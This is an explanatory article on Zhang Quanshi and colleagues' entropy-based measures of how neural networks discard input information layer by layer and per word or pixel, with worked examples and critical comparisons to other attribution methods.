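# Zhang Quanshi's measures of how neural networks discard input information

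## What does it mean for a network to discard information, and how can it be measured?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its feature or hidden state, from the previous layer's list. Much of the input is irrelevant to the output. For example, a network that identifies bird species hardly needs the exact shade of the sky behind the bird, and a network that judges whether a film review is favourable doesn't need most occurrences of "the" and "it". Such detail largely stops affecting the numbers somewhere between the first layer and the last. Zhang Quanshi and co-authors call this loss information discarding, and they proposed a way to measure it for each layer and for each word or pixel.

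Zhang, who publishes as Quanshi Zhang, works on explaining neural networks at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The measures appeared mainly in two papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of them, *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), dealt with natural language processing (NLP). Chaoyu Guan and Xiting Wang shared first authorship. Wang and Xing Xie worked at Microsoft Research Asia, Di He at Peking University, and Guan, Zhang and Runjin Chen in Shanghai. Guan and colleagues presented the paper in a talk at the conference in June 2019.

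In the same month, Zhang posted a preprint on image networks, *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (2019), by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. On 13 June 2022, a rewritten version replaced it, with one more author and a new title, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (2022), by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. ICML published that version in July. The name of the central measure changed from "strict" to "computational" information discarding. Zhang is the corresponding author of both conference papers and the preprint.

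### Why existing scores do not compare across layers

By 2019 researchers had many attribution methods, also called saliency methods, which score how much each word or pixel contributes to a network's output. A common score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. Such scores can rank the words in one sentence, but they are hard to compare between layers or networks because their size depends on the size of the network's weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its input.

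Suppose a network has one input x, its first layer computes f = 3x, and its second layer outputs 2f, so the output is 6x. If the first weight is divided by four and the second is multiplied by four, then f = 0.75x and the output is 8f, which is still 6x for every x. But the gradient of the output with respect to the feature f rises from 2 to 8, and the gradient of f with respect to the input falls from 3 to 0.75. Anyone who used these gradients to measure importance would conclude that the network now works differently.

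Ma and colleagues tried this on VGG-16, an image network they had trained to classify birds, by rescaling pairs of neighbouring layers by a factor of four. The magnitudes of the gradient-based maps changed with the weights. As printed, their recipe also multiplies the later layer's bias (the constant it adds) by four, which would change the output, so the two networks are equivalent only if that bias keeps its old value. This error doesn't affect the point about gradients. They raised a related objection to Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total among the players who produced it. The pixels' Shapley values add up to the network's output score minus a baseline, so a network with larger outputs gets larger values. The values also concern only the final output, not the layers before it.

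Guan and colleagues met the same problem in language models. In one of their gradient maps, the words seem to contribute most to the third layer, but only because that layer's weights have large absolute values. They wanted a measure with "coherency", meaning that its values can be interpreted the same way across neurons, layers and models, and "generality", meaning that it does not depend on a particular architecture or task. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, seemed to have both properties. Its definition assumes little about the network, and Kinney and Atwal had shown in 2014 that it is not biased towards particular forms of relationship between two quantities.

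In a tutorial for the IJCAI 2020 conference, *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science* (XAI is explainable artificial intelligence), Zhang compared the maps produced by six explanation methods, remarked that they conflict, and called many such explanations "still heuristic technologies, rather than science". In Zhang's view, they had few theoretical foundations and there was no convincing way to evaluate them. The title of Zhang's Chinese-language article introducing the 2019 paper, published on the technology site Jiqizhixin, reflects the same concern. It translates as "The interpretability of neural networks, from empiricism to mathematical modelling". Zhang also criticised the existing mathematical theory of what networks can represent, because it often held only for shallow or infinitely wide networks and did not deal with recognisable parts of an image. On one slide, Zhang wrote that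 "Mathematic proof" is not equivalent to "understanding". The two papers on information discarding, which the tutorial presents together, address both complaints by borrowing a quantity from an established theory and reporting it for each word or pixel.

### Entropy and the information bottleneck

The quantity here is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. One flip of a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and two flips have about 1.39.

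Suppose a layer receives two coin flips and outputs only the number of heads. A count of zero or two settles both flips and leaves no uncertainty. A count of one leaves open which coin came up heads, an uncertainty of 0.69 nats. The count is one half of the time, so on average 0.35 nats remain. This average is the conditional entropy H(X|F), the uncertainty about the input X that remains once the feature F is known. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that the feature brings about:

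I(X;F) = H(X) − H(X|F) = 1.39 − 0.35 = 1.04 nats.

In this identity, the entropy of the inputs is the same for every layer, so layers differ only in the conditional entropy. Guan and colleagues therefore took that term as the amount of information a layer discards. It is an average, and they split it, as one can with the coins, into the uncertainty that remains about each sentence. That uncertainty depends on how many other sentences could have led to the same hidden state and how probable each of them is. The layer has kept everything in the sentence if no other sentence could have led to that state, and little if the probability spreads evenly over many sentences.

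A feature that discards information in this sense can still be a good one. According to the information bottleneck theory, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999 and others later applied to deep networks, a good feature keeps the information that predicts the label and discards the rest. A feature's score is I(F;Y) − βI(F;X), where Y is the label and β sets the penalty for each nat the feature retains about the input. Suppose the label in the coin example is whether the two flips agree. The number of heads predicts the label perfectly and retains 1.04 nats about the input. A feature that records only whether the count is one predicts it just as well but retains only 0.69 nats, so it scores higher. Ma and colleagues, in the 2019 preprint, acknowledged the theory as their inspiration and stressed that a high discarding score does not mean a poor feature.

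I(F;X) is hard to compute for a real network because it depends on the probabilities of all inputs and of all the features they produce, and nobody can write down the probability of every photograph. The preprint therefore considers only a small neighbourhood of a single input, which makes the calculation feasible and also gives a value for each pixel. This local measure is related to the mutual information in the bottleneck theory but is not the same quantity.

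### Noise within a tolerance

Few photographs, if any, produce exactly the same feature as a given photograph. Both papers therefore use perturbed inputs that produce almost the same feature, and treat all of these inputs as interchangeable for the layer. A number called the tolerance sets how much the feature can change and still count as unchanged.

The researcher adds random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to one input, with a separate width σ for each word or pixel. The researcher then runs the noisy input through the network and measures the squared distance between the layer's new feature and the one it computed from the original input, averaged over many draws of the noise. The goal is to find the widths that maximize the total entropy of the noise while keeping this average within the tolerance. No formula gives these widths for a deep network, so the papers use gradient descent, which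 adjusts them in small steps.

Gaussian noise of width σ has entropy log σ + ½ log(2πe), which is about log σ + 1.42 nats, and this is the number that the papers read as discarded information. Doubling the width adds 0.69. Because the noise on each input is independent of the noise on the others, the total is a plain sum with one term per pixel or word. (A word enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding, and all the numbers in the list receive noise of the same width.)

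The noise has to be maximised because zero noise would also stay within the tolerance but would reveal nothing. The papers justify this with the maximum-entropy principle, which selects, from all the distributions that satisfy a constraint, the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond it. In the supplement to their paper, Guan and colleagues give the example "It is very funny!". The embedding of "It" can change a great deal before the network's hidden state changes much, so its noise becomes wide, while the noise for "funny" stays narrow because a small change in its embedding has a large effect on the hidden state.

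Earlier researchers had also perturbed inputs to see what a network used, mostly by deleting parts of an image and filling the gap with a value they chose. Ma and colleagues objected that this filler is not always meaningless to the network. With noise, researchers don't have to choose a filler, and they can test many directions of change instead of the single one a deletion tests. The resulting measure also differs from attribution, which estimates how much a word adds to the output score. Guan and colleagues described their measure as closer to the confidence with which a layer uses the word.

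### A worked example

One can do the whole calculation by hand for a simple layer that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the pair (3x₁, x₂). Adding noise of width σ₁ to x₁ and σ₂ to x₂ changes the output by an expected squared distance of 9σ₁² + σ₂². If the tolerance is 2, the task is to maximize log σ₁ + log σ₂ subject to 9σ₁² + σ₂² = 2.

Widening either noise by one per cent adds the same amount to the sum of logarithms. At the best solution it must also use up the same amount of tolerance, because otherwise widening one noise and narrowing the other could increase the sum. This happens when the two terms are equal, 9σ₁² = σ₂² = 1, so σ₁ = 1/3 and σ₂ = 1. The entropies are about 0.32 nats for x₁ and 1.42 nats for x₂. By this measure the layer discards more of x₂, because x₂ moves the output only a third as strongly as x₁ and can have three times the noise. One can still work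 out both inputs exactly from the output, so "discards" here describes how weakly an input moves the feature, not whether it can be recovered.

Doubling the weights makes the layer output (6x₁, 2x₂). If the tolerance stays at 2, the constraint becomes 36σ₁² + 4σ₂² = 2, and both widths halve.

| Layer output | Tolerance | σ₁ | σ₂ | Entropy for x₁ (nats) | Entropy for x₂ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
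| (3x₁, x₂) | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| (6x₁, 2x₂) | 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −0.37 | 0.73 |
| (6x₁, 2x₂) | 8 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.42 |

Both entropies fall by 0.69 nats, and the one for x₁ turns negative. The entropy of a continuous quantity, unlike that of a coin flip, can be negative if its spread is narrow enough, here below a width of about 0.24. The fall is a problem because it would mean that the doubled layer discards less of its input, although halving its output gives back the old feature exactly and nothing about the input has been gained. The gap between x₁ and x₂ is 1.10 nats before and after, so comparing two inputs within one layer is still valid. Comparing layers is not, and Zhang and co-authors had wanted a new measure for that purpose. With a fixed tolerance, the noise method has the same dependence on weights that they had criticised in gradients.

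The last row of the table corrects for this by raising the tolerance from 2 to 8. Doubling the weights multiplies every squared change in the feature by four, so a tolerance four times as large restores the original widths and entropies. The tolerance therefore has to change with the layer's scale. Guan and colleagues divided the change in the hidden state by its variance, but Ma and colleagues objected in 2022 that this still left the permitted range of features undefined, so the entropies of different layers might correspond to different ranges.

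## How much of each word do language models keep?

Mutual information describes a layer's behavior across all the sentences a model might receive, but Guan and colleagues wanted a number for each word of a single sentence. They derived it in three steps, starting with the corpus, then the sentence, then the word.

### From a corpus to a word

Let X be the input sentence and S the hidden state. The paper starts from the conditional entropy, which is an average over all hidden states s:

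H(X|S) = ∫ p(s) H(X|s) ds

For one state, the uncertainty is H(X|s) = −∫ p(x′|s) log p(x′|s) dx′, where x′ runs over all the sentences that could have led to s. The last step divides this uncertainty among the n words:

H(X|s) = H(X₁|s) + H(X₂|s) + … + H(Xₙ|s)

This equation is true only if the words are independent of each other given the hidden state, which they often aren't. For example, when the earlier layer that counts heads in two coin flips outputs one, each coin alone has 0.69 nats of uncertainty, and the two add up to 1.39. But the pair has only 0.69 nats, because one coin determines the other. The sum is never less than the pair's actual uncertainty, so the assumption exaggerates the loss when a layer stores a combination of words, as it might with "not bad". Guan and colleagues adopted the assumption because earlier work on word attribution had used it widely. *A Unified Understanding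 of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later extended the measure to relationships between words.

### The loss

The paper approximates p(xᵢ|s) with Gaussian noise of width σᵢ on each word. The widths are those that minimise a loss with two terms:

L(σ) = E‖Φ(x + ε) − s‖² − λ Σᵢ H(X̃ᵢ|s)

Φ is the function that computes the hidden state from the sentence x, ε is the noise, and X̃ᵢ is the noisy version of word i. The first term is the average squared change in the hidden state. The second term favors higher entropy, and the weight λ sets how much change in the hidden state is acceptable for a given gain in entropy. This version has no explicit tolerance, but a larger λ has the same effect as a larger tolerance.

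The paper justifies the first term as maximum-likelihood estimation. If the log-probability of a noisy sentence given s falls in proportion to the squared change in the state, then minimising that change selects the noise that makes the perturbed sentences most probable.

A word whose embedding has K numbers has noise entropy K log σᵢ + (K/2) log(2πe). Substituting this, dropping the constants and dividing by Kλ gives the loss that Guan and colleagues used in practice:

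L(σ) = −Σᵢ log σᵢ + (1/Kλ) E‖Φ(x + ε) − s‖² / σ_S²

σ_S² is the variance of the hidden state, estimated from a sample of sentences. Dividing by it keeps the widths the same when all the weights of a linear layer double.

For a layer that only adds up its words with weights wᵢ, setting the derivative with respect to σᵢ to zero gives the minimum at σᵢ = σ_S √(λ/2) / |wᵢ|, so a word with twice the weight gets noise half as wide. Frozenmad (2019), a contributor to Microsoft's public code for the method, ran this case in a tutorial with five made-up words and weights of 10, 20, 5, −20 and −10. After 5,000 steps of optimisation, the widths were 0.0032, 0.0017, 0.0063, 0.0016 and 0.0032, close to the proportions given by the formula. The optimiser therefore works in a case where the answer is known, though a linear layer is much easier than a language model.

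### Coherency and generality

Guan and colleagues claim that their measure is coherent, meaning that its values have the same meaning across neurons, layers and models. They base this claim on Kinney and Atwal's result about exact mutual information. The paper does not prove that the result also holds for noise widths, which depend on the independence assumption, a Gaussian shape and the neighbourhood of a single sentence.

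They argued that their measure was general because the definition of mutual information requires neither the smooth activations that gradient methods need nor the image-specific operations used by methods that invert a network's features. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, cited the paper on this point when they chose their own information-based method. In practice, however, the earlier paper's method also needs smoothness, because it finds the widths by gradient descent, which means differentiating through the network.

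### Importance and attributes

The amount of information a network keeps about a word can differ greatly from the word's importance to the output. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, and the input is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6. Measured from a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes nothing to the output and x₂ contributes all of it. But the output is three times as sensitive to x₁, so the noise on x₁ is only a third as wide as the noise on x₂, and by this measure the network keeps more information about x₁. The noise widths also have no sign, so they can't show whether a word made a review look favourable or unfavourable.

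Guan and colleagues also tried to find out which attributes of a word a layer uses. They represented each attribute by a set of words, such as "happy", "sorrowful" and "sad" for emotional adjectives. Their score is the log-probability of the actual word given the hidden state, minus the average log-probability of the words in the set. The published formula also subtracts a baseline for random words from both terms, but the baseline cancels. A low score means the state fits the other words in the set almost as well as the actual one, so the layer has kept the attribute but little that is specific to the word.

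Their example was "unhappiness" in the phrase "domestic tension and unhappiness". The scores fell with depth in all four models they studied, which they took to mean that later layers rely more on attributes. In every model except the Transformer, "negative emotion" had the lowest score, while broad attributes such as "noun" scored higher.

This example covers one word in one phrase, and the score's fall with depth may not be a separate finding. If the probabilities come from the fitted noise, as the paper's approximation implies, the score equals the average squared distance between the embedding of "unhappiness" and those of the other words, divided by 2σ². The score would then fall wherever the noise widened, regardless of how the layer processed emotion.

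### Comparisons with older methods

The paper compares the measure with three others: the gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and a perturbation method that Fong and Vedaldi had designed for images. LRP starts from a neuron and passes a relevance score back through the network to the words.

The first comparison comes closest to having a known answer. Guan and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running state, to reverse strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The network had two layers and an attention mechanism for looking back at the input, and its test accuracy was 81.21%. They then mapped the noise widths for the last hidden layer at each time step. At one step, just after the network had received its own latest output letter, b, the state mainly encoded c and b from the output so far and a, b and c from the original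 string. They interpreted this as the network using its latest letters to find the matching place in the original string and reading the next letter, a, from there.

The gradient and perturbation maps show the same pattern less clearly, as does Integrated Gradients, a more advanced gradient method, in the supplement. The LRP map doesn't show it. Most of the methods therefore show the network doing the same thing. The advantage claimed for the new method is a clearer picture, which isn't necessarily more accurate, particularly for a network that gets almost a fifth of its answers wrong.

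For the second comparison, they trained an LSTM with four bidirectional layers on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They joined each layer's hidden states at all time steps into one long vector and measured how much of each word it kept. The measured information fell steadily from layer to layer. The perturbation map was similar but noisier, and the gradient and LRP maps had no consistent pattern. Exact mutual information cannot rise from one layer to the next here, because each layer computes its states entirely from the layer below. The new measure agrees with this theory, unlike the gradient and LRP maps. But because theory already rules out a rise, we learn little about this particular network from the fall. Which words fade first is more informative.

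The third comparison used three-layer Transformer encoders, in which every word's state can draw directly on every other word's. Guan and colleagues trained them on SST-2 with different L2 penalties, which discourage large weights. With a penalty of 10⁻⁴, the last hidden layer encoded only the word "rare" from a sentence that called a film a "rare bird". With half that penalty, the layer also encoded "charm" but still not "memorable". The researchers suggested that losing such words may be why strongly penalized models are less accurate, and that a developer should lower the penalty. A developer couldn't readily learn this from the gradient maps. Accuracy on held-out sentences could also reveal that the penalty was too high, but not which words the model had lost.

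### Four models on three tasks

In the main study, Guan and colleagues compared BERT with three models that had no pre-training: a Transformer, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short windows of words. BERT is a 12-layer Transformer that Google had pre-trained to fill in masked words in a large body of text. The researchers trained all four models on SST-2, CoLA and QQP. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, and in QQP it is to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The CoLA scores are Matthews correlations, for which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

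| Task | BERT | LSTM | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 93.23% | 84.86% | 82.45% | 82.00% |
| QQP (accuracy) | 91.29% | 86.58% | 76.37% | 80.99% |
| CoLA (correlation) | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues first examined the hidden state that feeds the output layer, which in BERT is the final state of a marker at the start of the sentence. In the example sentences for all three tasks, BERT separated stopwords (very common words such as "the") from the rest. To check this, they sampled 100 sentences from each dataset and counted the words that each model used most often. They published the result for SST-2, where BERT's words included "film", "little" and "comedy", while the other models' included "and", "the" and "a". A model that kept words at random would also have stopwords at the top of its list because they are common, so the count is good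 evidence that BERT filters them out but weak evidence that the other models preferentially keep them.

The LSTM and the CNN tended to use unbroken runs of words, while BERT and the Transformer used several separate segments. On CoLA, the LSTM used almost the whole sentence, and Guan and colleagues suggested that its recurrent structure makes it hard to drop a few irrelevant words from the middle. But the LSTM's correlation on that task was only 0.13, so it had barely learned to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Its use of almost the whole sentence may have more to do with failed training than with recurrence.

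They then followed one SST-2 sentence, "rare bird has more than enough charm to make it memorable", through the layers. BERT first discarded words with little meaning, such as "to" and "it", and in its last layers discarded words with little bearing on sentiment, such as "enough". It kept "charm" and "memorable". The Transformer also kept "memorable" but failed to separate "to" from "bird". The LSTM gradually narrowed to the first part of the sentence and lost "memorable". The CNN has no comparable sequence because four of its layers work in parallel on windows of different widths.

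*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) supports the account of BERT with a different method and far more sentences. The method, DiffMask, trains a small classifier to predict from BERT's hidden states which words can be replaced without changing the output. Across the 1,101 validation sentences of a finer-grained version of the same sentiment dataset, BERT could do without determiners, pronouns and punctuation but needed adjectives and nouns.

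Finally, Guan and colleagues tracked mutual information during training. In BERT it barely changed, apart from some adjustment in the last few layers. In the LSTM it rose and then fell. They interpreted this as the network first passing on as much of the input as possible, then discarding unnecessary information. The difference is to be expected, because BERT started with pre-trained weights while the LSTM was trained from scratch.

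### Pre-training or architecture?

Guan and colleagues credited much of BERT's advantage to pre-training. Their comparison can't establish this, because BERT was the only pre-trained model and also differed from the others in architecture or size. The fairest test would compare it with a BERT of the same size without pre-training, but the study didn't include one.

Frozenmad's tutorial applies the measure to the "rare bird" sentence, using the third layer of a BERT that was pre-trained but not trained on sentiment. The noise was narrowest for "memorable" (0.134), "charm" (0.136), "rare" (0.144) and "bird" (0.156), and much wider for "it" (0.242) and "to" (0.263). This suggests that, in this sentence at least, BERT already kept more information about the meaningful words without training on the task.

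In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) varied the training objective while holding the architecture nearly constant. They trained single-layer LSTMs to classify sentiment, and trained some of them to fill in masked words as well. By a different estimate of mutual information, the added task raised how much each hidden state kept about its own word from 2.32 to 3.66. So the objective matters, not only the architecture. But the experiment measured how much the states kept overall, whereas BERT stood out in the 2019 study for which words it kept.

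### Are the maps faithful?

The abstract of the 2019 paper calls the explanations "consistent and faithful". An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network does, and the paper doesn't test this numerically. Most of its evidence is heat maps of single sentences, which the reader judges by eye. BERT's map looks better than the LSTM's because it highlights the words a person would choose. De Cao and colleagues explain that such a judgement can't establish faithfulness because people know which words matter to the task but not which ones the model relied on. If a bad model relies on the wrong words, a faithful map should highlight those words and look wrong to the reader.

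De Cao and colleagues built a task with a known answer. A small network receives up to ten digits and a query such as "8 and 1", and has to decide whether there are more 8s than 1s. It was right more than 99% of the time. Its hidden states showed that the first layer separates the digits in the query from the rest, so the next layer must count them. A faithful map should therefore give equal credit to every 8 and every 1. They scored each method by its average divergence from this ideal, from 0 for a perfect match to 0.69 for no overlap. The 2019 measure scored 0.24, slightly better than Integrated Gradients at 0.27. Another noise-based method, by Schulz and colleagues, scored 0.18, and DiffMask scored 0.00.

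The measure did poorly on this test, but the test doesn't quite fit it. De Cao and colleagues used their own implementation, with λ set to 10⁻⁴, and treated the measure as showing each input's contribution to the output, which Guan and colleagues had said it did not. When the 8s far outnumber the 1s, changing one digit hardly affects the answer, so its noise can be wide even though the network counted it. The result is a good reason not to use the noise widths to judge which inputs a decision relied on, but it doesn't show that they mismeasure how much a layer's state depends on each word.

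### The top layers of masked language models

Later in 2019, Voita, Sennrich and Titov reported a result in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that seems to contradict the steady fall of information in BERT. They trained six-layer Transformers with the same architecture and data on three objectives: translating, predicting the next word, and filling in masked words as BERT does. For the 1,000 most frequent words and word fragments, they collected the vectors at 5 million positions, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the word at each position. Mutual information fell with depth in the next-word model and, more gently, in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Because mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, they also checked how often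 a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, and the curves looked very similar.

Voita and colleagues looked at the vector at a word's own position, while Guan and colleagues took all the positions in a layer together. Suppose one layer moves a word's identity from position 1 to position 2, and the next layer copies it back. Position 1 loses the information and then regains it, but the layer as a whole has it throughout. Voita and colleagues also note that a recovery of this kind is "impossible when analyzing entire layers", so the extra information must have come from other positions.

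The models also differ. A masked-word model must predict the word at each position, and the recovery seems to come from this task. When Voita and colleagues replaced words with random ones, the vectors lost information about the replacement from layer to layer and gained information about the correct word. The top layers were forming a prediction, which matches the input only if the word was not replaced. Guan and colleagues studied a BERT they had fine-tuned to classify whole sentences, which no longer has to predict words. The two findings are therefore compatible, though neither study tested whether a fine-tuned BERT still shows the recovery at individual positions.

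## How was the measure extended to images, and what did it find?

Much of the 2019 study compared one layer's noise widths with the next layer's. When Ma and colleagues adapted the measure to images in 2022, they changed it mainly to make such comparisons fair. They also added a measure of how well a decoder can recover the image from a feature, and a score for whether a network discards more of the background than of the object.

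### Computational information discarding

The main measure, computational information discarding (CID), is again the entropy of the Gaussian noise that the input can take within a tolerance: log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe) for pixel i, summed over the pixels for the whole image. What is new is how the method sets the tolerance, the average squared change it allows in the feature f = h(x):

E‖h(x + ε) − f‖² ≈ β δ_f²

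Here δ_f² is the layer's sensitivity to small noise on this image. To find it, one adds noise of the same tiny width ξ to every pixel, takes the average squared change in the feature, and divides by ξ². The constant β is the same for every layer and network.

Ma and colleagues set β to 1.5×10⁻⁴. For a layer that is nearly linear over this range, the tolerance is the change that would result from adding noise of width √β (about 0.012) to every pixel. In their 2019 preprint, they had allowed 1.5 times the change caused by small noise with a setting of 0.01. If that setting was the noise's width, the two tolerances are the same, since 1.5 × 0.01² = 1.5×10⁻⁴.

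This fixes the problem in the earlier example of the layer with doubled weights. For the output (3x₁, x₂), δ_f² is 9 + 1 = 10, so β = 0.2 gives a tolerance of 2. Doubling the weights raises δ_f² to 40 and the tolerance to 8, so the widths stay at 1/3 and 1.

Ma and colleagues are only partly right that Guan and colleagues left this range undefined. Dividing by the hidden state's variance, as the 2019 loss does, also corrects for doubled weights. In a linear layer it determines the range too, because the change at the minimum is the variance times a constant that depends only on λ and the size of the input. But in a nonlinear layer, the same λ can allow one feature to change more than another. The 2022 method prevents this by adjusting λ until the change reaches βδ_f².

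Replacing the variance with δ_f² has a less obvious effect. The variance reflects how much a hidden state differs between sentences, whereas δ_f² is the layer's sensitivity around one image. Dividing by it removes the overall level of sensitivity from the measure and leaves only the differences between pixels. A layer that outputs (x₁/1000, x₂/1000) has the same CID as one that outputs (x₁, x₂). For a nearly linear layer, the average CID per pixel works out as

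½ log(2πeβ) + ½ log(A/G)

where A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the layer's squared sensitivities to the individual pixels. The two means are equal, and CID is at its lowest, when the layer is equally sensitive to every pixel. With β = 0.2, the average is 0.61 nats for (x₁, x₂) and 0.87 for (3x₁, x₂). A high CID therefore means that the feature depends on some pixels much more than on others, not that it depends weakly on the image as a whole.

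Rescaling the layers of VGG-16 by a factor of four changed the gradient-based maps, but Ma and colleagues found that it left CID and the decoder-based measure, RU, unchanged. For CID, this follows from the formula. When a feature shrinks to a quarter of its size, its squared changes and δ_f² both shrink to a sixteenth, so the rescaling cancels out. The 2019 measure and a gradient map divided by its own average would pass the test for the same reason. The test is therefore a good reason to normalise, but it doesn't show that CID describes a network better than a normalised gradient would.

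### Reconstruction uncertainty and concentration

Reconstruction uncertainty (RU) measures how poorly a decoder can recover each pixel. Ma and colleagues trained a second network to turn a layer's features back into images. They then added noise to an image, computed the feature, decoded it, and compared each reconstructed pixel x̂ᵢ with the original:

RUᵢ = ½ log E(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + ½ log(2πe)

The method uses the noise that maximises total RU within the tolerance βδ_f². A weak decoder also makes errors, so RU values are comparable only between decoders of the same design. Ma and colleagues used a decoder with six residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) and found that using eight made little difference to the maps. The decoders usually reconstructed edges better than textures and colours.

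CID and RU can differ widely for the same pixel. Suppose a photograph shows a white wall and the network gives one of the wall's pixels a weight of zero. The noise on that pixel can be increased without limit, so its CID is infinite. But a decoder can infer the pixel's colour from its white neighbours, so its RU is low. CID is low and RU is high when a layer uses every pixel but blends them so thoroughly that no decoder can separate them.

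The third quantity compares two regions of the image:

concentration = average CID of background pixels − average CID of object pixels

A concentration of 0.69 nats means that the noise on the background is typically twice as wide as the noise on the object. Ma and colleagues regard a high value as a sign of efficiency, because a network that classifies objects should discard the background first.

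### Which networks discard more?

Ma and colleagues trained most of their networks on CUB200-2011, a set of bird photographs with species labels, or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Deeper networks usually had higher CID and RU than shallower ones. A larger β raised every CID, but CID still rose from one residual block of a ResNet to the next at each value of β they tried.

They also trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and found that the autoencoders' CID curves resembled those of classifiers. An autoencoder needs the whole image, unlike a classifier, so the resemblance would be surprising if CID measured lost information. It makes more sense if CID reflects how unevenly a feature depends on the pixels.

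To measure concentration, Ma and colleagues used photographs cropped to one and a half times the width and height of the bird's bounding box. In the low layers, VGG networks concentrated less on the bird than the older and shallower AlexNet, but in the high layers they concentrated more. Ma and colleagues suggested that the low layers of VGG take in the background to learn more varied features. Concentration changed sharply in the last few layers, and they took this to mean that the fully connected layers quickly discard irrelevant detail.

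In another experiment, Ma and colleagues damaged VGG-16 and VGG-19 by giving one late layer only four filters instead of 512, then trained the original and damaged networks to tell birds from random images. CID was much higher at the damaged layer, as expected of a bottleneck. The preprint has a similar result for ResNets with a narrow extra block. But the damaged VGG networks also had slightly higher concentration. They explained that such a network can encode only a few simple features of the bird and so ignores the background earlier. That is plausible, but it means that higher concentration doesn't always indicate a better network.

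Two further experiments tested ways of making networks smaller. Pruning removes a network's least important weights. When Ma and colleagues pruned a VGG-16, its CID fell slightly, with no clear change in RU or concentration. They report in their supplement that removing 93.3% of the weights did not significantly change the pixel maps. In distillation, a network learns to imitate a teacher network. AlexNets that learned from a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 had lower CID than an AlexNet trained normally.

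Ma and colleagues interpreted these two falls in CID differently. They wrote that the distilled networks "preserve more information", but added that distillation might make features more sensitive to noise. They described the pruned networks as less able to remove redundant information. Since CID fell in both cases, it can't show on its own whether a network has improved.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, had the opposite effect. An AlexNet trained this way, using a ten-step attack, had higher CID and higher concentration than a normally trained one. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) had already shown mathematically a related result, that adversarial training penalises Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the image affect the features. Yet they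 could reconstruct images almost completely from the features of such networks, by starting from random noise and searching for an image with matching features. In their account, the detail is still in the features but the classifier can't use it. The white-wall pixel also combines low sensitivity with good reconstruction.

The two results aren't equivalent, because Fisher information falls when features become less sensitive to all pixels alike, but CID doesn't change. The higher CID suggests that adversarial training also made AlexNet's sensitivity more uneven, which fits the network's higher concentration.

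### Does a higher CID mean a more robust network?

Ma and colleagues claim that a high CID usually indicates robustness to noise, and tested this on the original VGG-16 and three pruned versions. For each bird photograph, they computed the adversarial noise just large enough to change the network's answer to each of the 20 most probable wrong species. They defined robustness as the average size of this noise and measured CID at the last fully connected layer.

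| Weights remaining | Change in CID | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.00276 |
| 38.0% | −0.003 | 0.00281 |
| 12.8% | −0.005 | 0.00254 |
| 8.0% | −0.033 | 0.00109 |

One of the four networks, which keeps 38.0% of its weights, breaks the trend: it has lower CID than the original but is slightly more robust. The difference is under 2% and may be chance, but it also fits earlier findings. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that moderate pruning can make a network more robust, while excessive pruning makes it less so. If the same happened here, robustness rose and then fell as weights were removed, while CID only fell.

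Most of the trend comes from the network that kept only 8.0% of its weights. If the CID values are averages per pixel, as in several of the other experiments, its noise widths are only about 3% narrower than the original network's, while its robustness is 61% lower. Heavy pruning could have reduced both even if they are not closely related.

The normalisation is another reason for doubt. Ma and colleagues distinguish a network's insensitivity to noise from its accuracy on noisy images, and link CID only to insensitivity. They note that a model that outputs zero for every image would be perfectly robust in this sense. But dividing by δ_f² removes overall sensitivity from CID. The layer that outputs (x₁/1000, x₂/1000) has the same CID as the one that outputs (x₁, x₂), although it is a thousand times less sensitive.

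### CID as a heat map

The feature depends most on pixels with low CID, so a map of CID can also serve as an ordinary heat map. Ma and colleagues compared this map with LRP and with CAM and Grad-CAM, which highlight the regions that raise a class's score. They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on uncropped bird photographs and scored each map by how much of the bird's bounding box its high-importance pixels covered.

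| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.493 | 0.578 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.507 |
| CAM | 0.367 | – |
| LRP | – | 0.489 |

CID scored highest on both networks, although it isn't meant to locate objects. But, as with the word maps, a good-looking result isn't evidence that the method is faithful to the network, since a network might recognise ducks partly by the water behind them.

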